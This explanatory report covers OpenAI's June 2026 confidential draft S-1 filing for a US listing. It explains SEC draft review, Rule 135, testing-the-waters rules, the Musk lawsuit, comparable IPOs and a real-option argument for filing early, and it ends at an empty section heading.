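# OpenAI's confidential filing for a US stock listing, June 2026

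## What OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026, and what kind of company it is

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Form S-1 is the registration statement that a US company files before an initial public offering (IPO), and it sets out the company's finances and risks. In an IPO, or listing, a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and the shares then trade on a stock exchange. Because OpenAI filed confidentially, SEC staff could start reviewing the draft without the public seeing it. OpenAI warned in the same announcement that it might stay private for some time, and it was still private in early December 2026.

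OpenAI's *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) consists of four sentences and a paragraph of legal text. It begins "We recently submitted a confidential S-1" but does not say when. OpenAI wrote, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it." It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while" because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which it did not name. But in the last of the four sentences, OpenAI called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and wrote that the filing gave it "the option to go public sooner" if that proved best. The legal paragraph identifies the text as a Rule 135 notice and makes clear that OpenAI was not yet offering shares. US law allows companies to use this kind of short notice to announce a planned offering before the registration statement is public.

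The notice gives no price, number of shares, bank, exchange or target date. Some of that is normal at this stage. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's closest rival, had published its own Rule 135 notice a week earlier, also without a price or a number of shares. But Anthropic said its offering depended on the SEC's review, market conditions and "other factors", which is close to standard wording, while OpenAI said its timing depended on plans of its own that it did not describe.

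Most of the other details in the press that week came from unnamed sources. In *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, a Bloomberg report, Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) cited "people familiar with the matter" who said OpenAI was working with the investment banks Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley and could list as soon as the autumn. The report added that the details could change. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) gave the same timing but credited Bloomberg for it, so it is not independent confirmation. Two smaller outlets gave further details without a source. StorageNewsletter's *OpenAI Has Confidentially Submitted a Draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) added JPMorgan as a third bank and a listing window between September and November, and investingLive (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "apparently" aiming for September.

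OpenAI had said much less on the record. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told the Associated Press in April that she wanted the company "to be ready" but would not give a timeline, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). When Bloomberg asked in May about plans to file, OpenAI replied that it regularly looked at "a range of strategic options", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026). The autumn 2026 date therefore came from reporters' sources and was never announced by OpenAI, which matters for interpreting the later talk of a "delay".

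OpenAI announced the filing on 8 June but has confirmed only that it filed "recently". StorageNewsletter puts the submission "on or around May 22" and investingLive gives 22 May, both without a source. The date probably comes from the Bloomberg Law report of 20 May, in which one unnamed person said that the filing could come "as soon as Friday", 22 May, but that the exact timing was uncertain. Later writers seem to have reported this forecast as fact. StorageNewsletter is also inconsistent, since it says the filing came two days after the verdict in a lawsuit that ended on 18 May, which would make it 20 May. Late May is still plausible, so OpenAI may have filed before its rival Anthropic, which announced first, writing on 1 June that it had submitted its draft "today".

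### What an IPO is, with SpaceX as the example

On 12 June, four days after OpenAI's announcement, shares in SpaceX began trading on the Nasdaq. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had bought his AI company, xAI, earlier in the year. Its numbers are useful for explaining the basic terms.

SpaceX raised about $75 billion by selling a little over 555 million shares at $135 each, the most any company had ever raised in an IPO, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Its valuation was much larger because a valuation is the share price multiplied by all existing shares, including those not for sale. At $135 a share, it came to about $1.77 trillion, as the financial news service RTTNews reported. The price investors paid for roughly 4% of SpaceX was thus used to value the whole company.

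A company's valuation can change quickly without the company receiving any money. SpaceX's shares rose 19% on the first day, from $135 to $160.95, which took its valuation past $2 trillion. Shareholders gained, but SpaceX received no extra cash for the shares it had already sold at $135. Investors and analysts can also disagree about what a company is worth. Michigan Public reported that analysts at the research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half the valuation implied by the price buyers paid, by estimating its future cash earnings and discounting them to the present.

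The banks act as intermediaries between the company and those buyers. They help draft the prospectus, the part of Form S-1 that investors read, and take the company's managers to meet large investors on a roadshow. They collect orders and advise on a price that the orders will support. They then usually underwrite the offering, which means buying the new shares from the company at a small discount and reselling them. Underwriters often also get an option to buy extra shares in case demand is strong, and SpaceX gave its banks 30 days to use one. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley would do this work for OpenAI if it has in fact hired them.

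A private company has no daily share price. Its valuation comes from its most recent sale of shares to investors, which may have taken place months earlier at a price negotiated privately with a small number of buyers. On that basis, OpenAI's valuation in June 2026 was $852 billion.

### From a nonprofit to a company that could list

Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shares for sale, to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. They worried about what would happen if one person or one profit-seeking company controlled the technology. By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created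 the for-profit arm in 2019 under what RTTNews calls a "capped-profit" model, which limited investors' returns. Microsoft became its largest backer, investing $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

A capped-return subsidiary of a charity is awkward to list on a stock exchange, and OpenAI replaced that structure on 28 October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the company had completed a recapitalisation, a change in its ownership structure. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Foundation controls the company and received a stake that Taylor valued at about $130 billion, with more to come if the company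 reaches a certain valuation. The change took nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which led OpenAI to alter its plans.

OpenAI Group PBC is the company that would list. That same autumn, Altman called an IPO the "most likely path" for OpenAI given its capital needs, according to a June ABC News report. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) took the remark about things being easier in private as a hint that the conversion away from nonprofit control was "still unresolved". This seems wrong on both counts, since the conversion had closed more than seven months earlier and had left the nonprofit in control.

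After restructuring, OpenAI went back to private investors. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had closed a $122 billion funding round at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, a figure that includes the cash just raised. This is consistent with the valuation of $730 billion before the new money that RTTNews reported in late February, when OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of the round. The investors in the round were paying for about a seventh of the company.

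That first $110 billion came from three firms. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank $30 billion each. OpenAI called the total "committed capital", but according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), $35 billion of Amazon's share depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone. More than a quarter of the largest private fundraising on record was therefore not yet guaranteed.

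The investors were buying into a very large business that lost money. In March, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualised (a month's revenue multiplied by twelve, not revenue earned over a full year). ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, and business customers brought in more than 40% of revenue. OpenAI did not publish a profit figure with these numbers, but ABC News reported that the company was spending more than it made because of the cost of building AI. OpenAI lost its place at the top of the private market in late May, when Anthropic passed it by raising $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, as an article on Morningstar's site noted. The valuations of $1 trillion or more reported for OpenAI in June were forecasts of what it might be worth in an IPO.

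### The lawsuit that could have undone the structure

One threat to a listing remained through the spring, a lawsuit that Musk had filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. He argued that they had turned a charity to which he had given $38 million into a business run for private profit. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled. A bank probably could not have sold shares in the company while a court might still order it dismantled.

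On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman (2026) wrote in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the decision could clear the way for an IPO. Because Musk had missed the three-year limit for such claims, the jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. His lawyer promised an appeal. The judge suggested that it would be difficult, since the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact and the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer. The lawsuit had become a much smaller risk for buyers of OpenAI shares, but some risk remained because of the planned appeal.

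### The essay of the same day

OpenAI's second text on 8 June was a much longer essay by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, where the wonder of electric light mattered less in the end than what people did with it. (InvestmentNews gives the essay's title as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", which is close to the title of Taylor's post from the previous October.) Altman and Pachocki say OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which ABC News describes as AI that surpasses humans at many tasks.

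The essay gives a date only for the automated researcher. Altman and Pachocki write that by March 2028 OpenAI may have "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems", working alongside its staff. They expect AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. This is the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. However, the essay describes a partnership with human researchers and rejects full automation as unfulfilling and dangerous. Altman and Pachocki also argue that alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, is so hard that researchers will need AI to help with it. They want an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and slow frontier development "when needed", partly because no single company can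 easily escape commercial competition.

Altman and Pachocki describe all this as OpenAI's "third phase". In the first it did research, in the second it became a product company, and now it means to make advanced AI cheap and plentiful enough for everybody. That would plainly take a great deal of money, but the essay contains nothing about the plan's cost, the S-1 or a share sale. InvestmentNews called it an implicit investor pitch and thought the shared date "unlikely to be coincidental". That may be right, but Altman and Pachocki drew no connection in the essay between automated research and the date of a listing.

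### Where things stood in December 2026

OpenAI did not go public that autumn. Friar had told staff in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said at a conference in California on 4 November that he expected it to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gave the expected date as the first half of that year. OpenAI was still asking private investors for up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it had hoped for in September.

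## What a confidential filing is and what it commits a company to

In a "confidential filing", a company sends the SEC a draft registration statement for nonpublic review, as OpenAI did with its draft S-1. Submitting a draft does not legally count as filing it, SEC staff explain in *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a set of questions and answers for companies, though most people call it filing, as Fortune (2026) and Axios both did. Nobody at the company has to sign the draft, the auditors do not have to formally consent to the use of their report, and the company does not yet pay the registration fee.

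Section 5(c) of the Securities Act of 1933, the main US law on selling new securities, bars a company from offering shares to the public before it has filed a registration statement. A confidential draft does not count as a filed statement, so the ban still applied to OpenAI's planned offering after 8 June.

When a company submits a draft, its only real commitment is a promise in the cover letter to publish the registration statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, if it decides to go ahead. It does not promise to list, and the SEC sets no deadline for listing or abandoning the plan.

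### From the first draft to the first trade

The company first writes the draft S-1 with its lawyers, its auditors and usually its banks. Companies of OpenAI's size rely on an SEC staff policy, *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), which calls for a "substantially complete" draft. The company may leave out accounts that it reasonably expects not to need by the time it files publicly. For example, large companies normally have to show three years of income statements. A company that submits a draft in mid-2026 but plans to file publicly in spring 2027 could omit 2023, because the three years would by then be 2024 to 2026. The company submits the draft through EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system, but the public can't see it there and knows only what the company announces or what leaks.

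SEC staff read the draft and reply with a comment letter, usually after about four weeks. They might ask the company to explain when it counts a sale as revenue, or to back up a claim about the size of its market. They check whether the company has told investors what the law requires, not whether the shares are worth buying. The company answers each comment and submits an amended draft. This can take several rounds, all of which stay private. A company that changes its mind can withdraw the draft or not send the next one.

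Waiting creates more work, though. The first public filing has to meet the rules in force on the day the company makes it, and its accounts have to be recent. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it will probably need audited accounts for 2026, which US rules generally require in an IPO from about mid-February. Those accounts did not exist when OpenAI submitted its draft, and SEC staff will want to review them too. A company that finished most of its review months ago is still well ahead of one that never started, but it cannot list at a few days' notice.

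The public filing changes the company's position much more than the draft did. The company files a complete S-1, with signatures, signed audit reports and the fee, and its earlier drafts also appear on EDGAR. Anyone can then compare the drafts and see, for instance, whether a warning about losses became stronger. SEC staff also release their comment letters and the company's replies, but no sooner than 20 business days after the registration statement takes effect, so people who buy shares in the IPO normally cannot read them first. The company can still stop, but it has to ask the SEC publicly to withdraw the statement, and by then its competitors have read its finances.

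Once 15 days have passed, the roadshow can start. The company gives a price range and the banks collect orders, often over a week or two. When the SEC staff have no more comments, the company asks the agency to declare the registration statement effective, which gives it legal permission to sell. The company and its banks then settle the final price and sign the underwriting agreement, usually on the evening before trading begins. Until then, the company can still postpone or cancel, although the change would be public. Signing commits it to sell the shares.

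### Why OpenAI did not use the JOBS Act

Confidential filing originated with the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which became law on 5 April 2012. Until then, a company planning an IPO had to file its first registration statement and every later amendment in public, according to the law firm Goodwin's *SEC Staff Expands Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025). The Act let "emerging growth companies" submit drafts confidentially instead. At first they had to publish the drafts 21 days before the roadshow, as Posner explains in *SEC Posts FAQs re Confidential Submission of Registration Statements*. Congress shortened this to 15 days in December 2015, and SEC staff added the change to the SEC's *Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act Frequently Asked Questions* (2017).

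But OpenAI is too big to be an emerging growth company. To qualify, a company must have had revenue of less than $1.235 billion in its last completed financial year, according to the SEC's *Emerging Growth Companies* (2024). Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion, more than ten times the limit, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month.

OpenAI could use the SEC staff policy that took effect on 10 July 2017, which lets companies of any size submit drafts for nonpublic review on the same 15-day condition. SEC staff widened the policy again on 3 March 2025. *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes two main changes. Companies that are already public can now submit drafts for later share sales however long ago they listed, whereas previously they could do so only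 within a year of listing. Any company can also leave the names of its banks out of its first draft, so it can start the review before formally engaging any. The 2017 change had already opened IPO drafts to all companies, as SEC staff said in the 2025 announcement, quoted in Goodwin's *The SEC Staff Enhances Draft Registration Statement Accommodations* (2025).

The steps are almost the same under the Act and under the policy, but the two differ in how securely they keep a draft secret. An emerging growth company's draft is confidential by statute. Other companies have to ask for confidential treatment and mark every page, and the SEC then protects the draft "subject to the provisions of applicable law". That law is mainly the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records but has an exception for confidential commercial information. SEC staff warn that a company's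 public statement about its offering may affect whether the SEC can refuse such a request, so OpenAI took on a small legal risk by announcing its draft. The exception would probably still cover unpublished accounts, which seem more likely to come out through a leak from someone who had worked on the draft.

The other difference is that Congress would have to repeal the JOBS Act provision, while SEC staff reserved the right to limit or end the policy themselves. They showed little sign of wanting to in 2026, when they were still expanding it. On 9 September, Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed* (2026) reported that staff had opened nonpublic review to some sellers of asset-backed securities, which are bonds paid out of pools of loans or similar assets.

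The INVEST Act, a package of changes to securities law, would write the policy into statute, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The House passed the package by 302 votes to 123, and it then went to a Senate committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Incentivizing New Ventures and Economic Strength Through Capital Formation (INVEST) Act*. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, five senators from both parties introduced a separate bill on the same subject, the *Encouraging Public Offerings Act of 2026*.

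A larger SEC proposal, from May 2026, could matter more to OpenAI after a listing than before it. The JOBS Act gives emerging growth companies up to five years of lighter disclosure duties after an IPO. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the proposal would give every newly public company five years, whatever its revenue, which would include OpenAI. It would not give larger companies the statutory protection for drafts. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* lists that protection among the benefits that would remain specific to emerging growth companies. The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October.

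### What Rule 135 allows a company to announce

A company may not offer shares before it files publicly. US law defines an "offer" so broadly that announcing a plan to sell shares could count as one if it makes investors want them. A notice that follows Rule 135 does not count as an offer under the part of the Act that contains the ban.

The rule, *Notice of proposed registered offerings* in the eCFR, requires the notice to state that it is not an offer and limits what else it may include. The company may give its name, the type, amount and basic terms of the securities, how much existing shareholders will sell, and the expected timing. It may also briefly describe how and why it is making the offering, state whether the offering is aimed at a particular class of buyers, and add any wording that other authorities require. The rule lists extra items for special cases, such as offers to employees.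 If the press gets something wrong, the company may correct it, but only with the information needed to do so.

The company has to describe the offering "without naming the underwriters". The rule includes no explanation for this, but the likely reason is that investors who know the bank's name know whom to call for shares. In 1959 the SEC decided that a press release about Arvida, a Florida property company, was an illegal early offer. The release had named the brokerage that would lead the sale, and investors had started asking for shares. OpenAI's notice does not name Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley, but because of this rule, that is no evidence against the reports that it had hired them.

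OpenAI's statement that it had not decided on timing clearly fits the rule's list of permitted items, which includes expected timing. Its remark that some plans were easier to carry out in private is harder to place, because it explains the timing and the rule mentions only the timing itself, though one could perhaps read it as part of the same item. The sentence about expecting a leak has no obvious place on the list, and the rule allows "no more than" what is listed.

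SEC staff do not seem to read the list entirely literally. PwC reproduces a 2009 staff interpretation that allows an IPO notice to mention that the company has not yet authorised the shares and that shareholders must approve them. This helps OpenAI only a little, because those details are closer to a basic term of the offering than its remark about leaks is. OpenAI's better defence is that stepping outside Rule 135 does not automatically break the law. The company would lose the guarantee that its notice won't count as an offer, and the SEC would then have to decide whether it was one. Telling investors that the company may not sell them shares for a long time does little to create demand. Still, a cautious lawyer would probably have cut the sentence about leaks.

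Altman and Pachocki published an essay on the same day that describes OpenAI's plans at length and in glowing terms. Companies can generally keep talking about their business, with some conditions, if they do so more than 30 days before the public filing and do not mention the offering. The essay does not mention the offering, and OpenAI did not file publicly in the following month.

### Testing the waters

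A company can talk to some investors in much more detail than this. In a "testing the waters" meeting, it gauges large investors' interest in an IPO before committing to one. The JOBS Act first allowed these meetings only for emerging growth companies. The SEC extended this to all companies with Rule 163B, which took effect on 3 December 2019. The SEC's *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019) explains the rule. A company like OpenAI would rely on Rule 163B. In its questions and answers on draft submissions, the SEC answers "No" to whether a larger company may hold such meetings, but that answer covers only the JOBS Act provision.

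The rule covers two kinds of investors. Qualified institutional buyers are, roughly, institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities, such as pension funds and large asset managers. Institutional accredited investors are somewhat smaller organisations. The company or its bank may speak or write to both kinds before or after the public filing. The company does not have to file its presentation with the SEC, but SEC staff can ask to see it. These communications still count as offers, so investors who later buy shares can sue over false or misleading statements in them.

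In 2012, SEC staff said they would not object if emerging growth companies treated meetings where managers present the company to investors as separate from a roadshow, despite the similarity. If such a meeting counted as a roadshow, the company would have to publish its drafts 15 days before the first one, and there would be no point in holding it. The same reasoning should apply to larger companies under Rule 163B.

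Supporters told the SEC in 2019 that these meetings would help companies choose the size and terms of an offering, and would spare them from revealing sensitive information if they decided against an IPO. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, doubted that the rule would lead to more IPOs. It wanted companies that later filed publicly to file their presentations too, so that other investors could compare the early pitch with the prospectus. The SEC did not require this. Large institutions can hear a company's pitch months before ordinary investors can read its accounts. Regulation FD, the rule against giving important information only to selected investors, does not prevent this because it generally applies to companies that are already public.

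In its notice, OpenAI did not mention meetings to get investors' views on a possible IPO. Its talks with private investors about new funding are separate, since those investors would be buying shares now in a private sale.

### Public filings, direct listings and tender offers

A company can still file its first S-1 publicly and get much the same review, but the public can then follow the process. An article on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' publications, says that a company with an unannounced draft can wait for a better market without the pressure of others' expectations, and can sometimes withdraw without the "stigma of a failed offering". OpenAI gave up some of this advantage when it announced its draft. Its finances stayed private, but each month without a listing drew news coverage.

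In a direct listing, existing shareholders start selling their shares on an exchange, and no bank buys new shares from the company to resell. The company usually raises no money this way, so a direct listing is a poor fit for one that needs as much as OpenAI does. A company planning a direct listing can still file confidentially to have its documents reviewed, as Spotify did before its direct listing in April 2018.

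A tender offer is an organised sale in which employees or early investors sell existing shares, normally to buyers the company has approved. The company raises no new money, does not need to file an S-1, and can remain private afterwards. OpenAI was working toward a tender offer when it announced its draft, according to Axios, so its employees had some prospect of cash without an IPO.

### Companies that waited or withdrew

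Reddit, the discussion site, announced on 15 December 2021 that it had confidentially submitted a draft. Technology shares then fell sharply, and Reddit did not file publicly until 22 February 2024. It began trading on 21 March, 27 months after the announcement. Investors had valued it at $10 billion in 2021, and the IPO valued it at about $6.4 billion. The grocery delivery company Instacart announced its draft on 11 May 2022, filed publicly on 25 August 2023 and began trading on 19 September, 16 months after the announcement. It had valued itself at $24 billion shortly before submitting the draft, and its IPO valued it at about $10 billion.

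If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, it will have waited about seven to thirteen months after its announcement, less time than Reddit or Instacart did, so the delay alone is weak evidence that something has gone wrong. But Reddit and Instacart were waiting mostly for the stock market to recover, whereas OpenAI announced its draft in the same week that investors bought $75 billion of SpaceX shares. Reddit and Instacart each began trading about four weeks after filing publicly. If OpenAI does the same, the public will have about a month with its full accounts before the shares trade, however long the SEC has had them.

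The office rental company WeWork shows what can happen in that month. It submitted a draft confidentially in December 2018, announced this the following April and filed publicly on 14 August 2019. Its private valuation was $47 billion. Investors who read the S-1 objected to its losses and to the power and business dealings of its founder, Adam Neumann, and the price they were willing to pay collapsed. Neumann resigned as chief executive in September, and WeWork withdrew the offering on the 30th. If WeWork had stopped while the S-1 was still a draft, outsiders could not have read it. Companies that stop at that stage often never announce that they submitted a draft, so nobody outside the SEC can say what share of confidential filings lead to a listing.

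## Why a company files before it wants to list

OpenAI said it filed in June, even though it might prefer to wait, because it wanted the option of listing sooner. Altman told staff the same thing that week, writing that "filing now gives us optionality if we want to go sooner", according to Babu in *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year,' the Information reports*. Neither statement spells out the reasoning, but it is probably that nobody knows when the best time to list will be, and SEC review takes months, so a company that has not filed would miss a good moment. Filing is cheap and the company can still abandon the plan, so it makes sense to file now even if it expects to wait.

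Two of these premises are too strong. A company that has not filed will miss only the shorter opportunities to list, and a filing is harder to abandon once it is publicly known.

### An example with invented numbers

A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a business step later. An oil company that leases a field, for example, can drill if the oil price rises. If it doesn't, the company can leave the field alone and lose only what it paid for the lease. Filing early gives a company the option to list at short notice, for the cost of preparing the draft and keeping it up to date.

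All the figures in this example are invented. A company plans to list in a year and raise $40 billion. It estimates a 10% chance that a favourable window will open before then and close before a company that has not filed could list. Investors in that window would pay 5% more for the same shares, or $2 billion more in total. Filing early costs an extra $20 million in lawyers, auditors and managers' time. The expected gain is 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million, which leaves $180 million after the extra cost.

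Let p be the chance of such a window, G the gain from using it and C the cost of filing. Filing early is worthwhile when p × G is greater than C, so the break-even chance is C ÷ G, which is 1% here.

Now suppose that everyone knows about the filing and that investors take a year without a listing as a bad sign. If no window opens, the company eventually raises $300 million less than if it had not filed early. At a 90% chance, that is an expected loss of $270 million, more than the $200 million expected gain. After fees, filing early now loses $90 million on average. If D is the $300 million penalty, filing early breaks even when the chance of a window is (C + D) ÷ (G + D), or about 14%. The fees hardly matter in either version. The decision depends on how likely a short window is and how much an unused filing reduces the amount raised later.

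### How long good moments last

*Rational IPO Waves* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2005) reports that 845 companies went public in the United States in 1996 and only 87 in 2002. It treats a listing as a real option. In its model, an inventor has a patented idea and needs money from an IPO to start production. Waiting costs the inventor profits, because the patent will expire. But listing uses up the option, and the market could get worse straight afterwards. The inventor would list at once if market conditions never changed, but because they do, private companies wait, and many of them list together when conditions improve enough.

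Three changes can start such a wave in the model. Investors may accept lower returns on shares in general and so pay more for them. Companies' expected profits may rise. Or people may become less certain how profitable new companies will be, which raises the price of those companies' shares because a small chance of huge profits is worth a lot.

Pástor and Veronesi tested this on US data from 1960 to 2002. More companies listed after two quarters of strong stock market returns, but high share prices relative to the accounting value of companies' equity made no significant difference. They counted 16 waves of listings, which lasted from 1 to 21 months, with a median of 5. Seven ended within four months.

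This is good evidence that favourable periods are often short. It is weaker evidence about the best time for OpenAI to list, because nearly all of these companies were tiny by comparison, and the number of IPOs is a poor guide to when investors will buy tens of billions of dollars of shares in one company. Favourable periods can also end abruptly. PayPay, a Japanese payments company owned by SoftBank, was expected to publish its price range on 2 March 2026 but delayed the start of its marketing, citing market conditions, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank's PayPay Is Said to Delay Start of US IPO Marketing* (2026).

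Filing early saves a company perhaps two or three months. Pástor and Veronesi cite a study of IPOs from 1985 to 1997 in which companies took an average of 72 days to get from filing to sale, with a range of 11 to 624 days. A company starting from nothing also has to write the draft before it files. One that has finished its SEC review can begin trading about four weeks after it files publicly, as Reddit and Instacart did. The time saved would decide whether a company could use a two-month window, but it would have mattered much less in the wave of 1986–87, which lasted 21 months.

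The saving also does not help if the company is not ready in other ways. Friar had said a listing before 2027 would depend on growth as well as paperwork, and in November Brockman still spoke of OpenAI being ready in 2027.

The model fits OpenAI badly in one respect, because its inventor cannot produce anything before the IPO and so loses a lot by waiting. OpenAI already had a large business and access to private money, so it gave up less. Pástor and Veronesi also tried a version in which people keep learning about a company before it lists. In that version, uncertainty does less to encourage listing, because it also makes waiting more valuable. A company that expects to learn a lot about its own technology in the next year has a reason to wait, and filing early lets it do so while keeping the chance of a quick listing.

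Some economists doubt that investors pay a fair price in busy IPO markets. Banerjee, Güçbilmez and Pawlina contrast explanations like this one with papers that describe such markets as temporary windows in which investors are optimistic or capital is cheap. In *IPOs Cycle and Investment in High-Tech Industries* (2003), Bouis built an option model based on disagreement among investors and limits on short selling, which is betting that a share will fall. Pástor and Veronesi concede that their results do not disprove the overpricing explanation. Filing early makes sense under either explanation, because both hold that good conditions for listing are temporary, but if the shares are overpriced, the company gains at the expense of the people who buy them.

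### How easily a company can change its mind

Many companies that file publicly never list. *Sell Or Die*, a study of what happens to these companies afterwards, gives average withdrawal rates of 12% in Europe and 30% in the United States. A working paper, *Venture Capital & the Decline of IPOs* (2026), found a rate of about 16% among 592 filings from 1996 to 2015, though its sample includes only companies that another company eventually bought. In its model, a company that has filed repeatedly chooses whether to complete the IPO, withdraw and sell the business, or wait. Companies withdrew 23.6% of filings made in cold markets and 8.1% of those made in hot ones, as one would expect if they treat a filing as an option.

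Some companies do well after withdrawing. In the same paper, about 28% of the venture-backed companies that withdrew later earned a positive risk-adjusted return, compared with about 23% of those that completed their IPOs. But only 54 such companies withdrew, so the 28% is 15 companies.

Being able to withdraw may also help a company get a better price. Busaba, Benveniste and Guo (2001) argued in *The option to withdraw IPOs during the premarket* that this option strengthens the company's bargaining position with investors, who may get no shares if they offer too little.

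But a company that withdraws may find it hard to come back. Earlier research summarised in *Sell Or Die* found that few companies try again after withdrawing, and that a withdrawal lowers the price of a second attempt. Investors may suspect a problem they can't see. They have some reason to, because companies often blame "market conditions" when the real cause was a lack of buyers, according to Renaissance Capital's *Withdrawal*. *Second time lucky?* (Dunbar and Foerster, 2008) found that venture capital backing and the lead bank's reputation were key predictors of a successful return. OpenAI has well-known private backers and, if the press reports are right, two of the most prestigious banks, so it would probably have a better chance of returning than most companies.

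These studies cover companies whose filings were public. OpenAI had submitted only a confidential draft, which should make it easier to change its mind, although the effect is hard to measure.

OpenAI's filing may also be a weaker sign of a coming IPO than most filings. In the working paper's model, the factor that does most to turn filings into listings is the founder's personal benefit from running a public company, such as status. Altman said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited to lead one, according to Fortune (2025).

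### When everyone knows about the filing

OpenAI announced its draft, and once people know about a filing, they start to expect a listing. The investment banker Brian White said in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* that "the market is now expecting it" and that the only question was when. Quartz (2026) reported that SoftBank's shares fell more than 12% on 26 June after The New York Times reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027. SoftBank's total commitment to OpenAI was due to reach about $65 billion by October.

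SoftBank's fall overstates the harm from disappointed expectations. It fell partly because technology shares were falling generally. Morning Sun reported that Japan's Nikkei index lost about 4% and South Korea's Kospi about 6% on the same day. SoftBank's shareholders also bore the loss, which could hurt OpenAI only indirectly, for example by making it harder for SoftBank to raise money to invest.

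A delay usually does more harm later in the process. Qualitas, which had already abandoned one listing in Malaysia, was due to finish taking investors' orders for its second attempt on 6 April but did not cancel until 26 April. The wait fed speculation that the deal was about to collapse, according to GlobalCapital's *How not to cancel an IPO*. OpenAI, by contrast, had not started taking orders or announced a date.

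OpenAI can also reply that people would have expected a listing anyway. Fortune had repeated a Reuters report from October 2025 that Friar was aiming to list in 2027, and other reports of an IPO followed in January and May. If press coverage alone would have caused half of the $300 million penalty in the invented example, only $150 million counts against the decision to file. The break-even chance then falls to about 8%, so a 10% chance of a short window is again enough to make filing early worthwhile.

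Another drawback of filing early is that the accounts in the draft go out of date, and the company has to pay to update them. But it would need the newer accounts whether or not it had filed early, and its answers to the SEC's harder questions should mostly still hold. Even if updating doubled the cost of filing in the example to $40 million, the break-even chance without a penalty would rise only from 1% to 2%.

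Securities law also limits what executives may say about a planned offering. These limits are a weak reason not to submit a draft, because the ban on early offers applies to a company planning an IPO whether or not it has submitted a draft. OpenAI still discussed its plans publicly. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reported that Altman had told Fortune the company would not rush to go public.

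The law also allows private talks with large investors. Banks traditionally reward investors for revealing what they think a company is worth by selling them shares below the expected market price. Research summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Early Investor Feedback Improves IPO Pricing* (2025) links earlier conversations with investors to better pricing. OpenAI had not held such meetings by late June, according to a CNBC report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*. This suggests it was not in a hurry to list.

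### Other reasons OpenAI may have had

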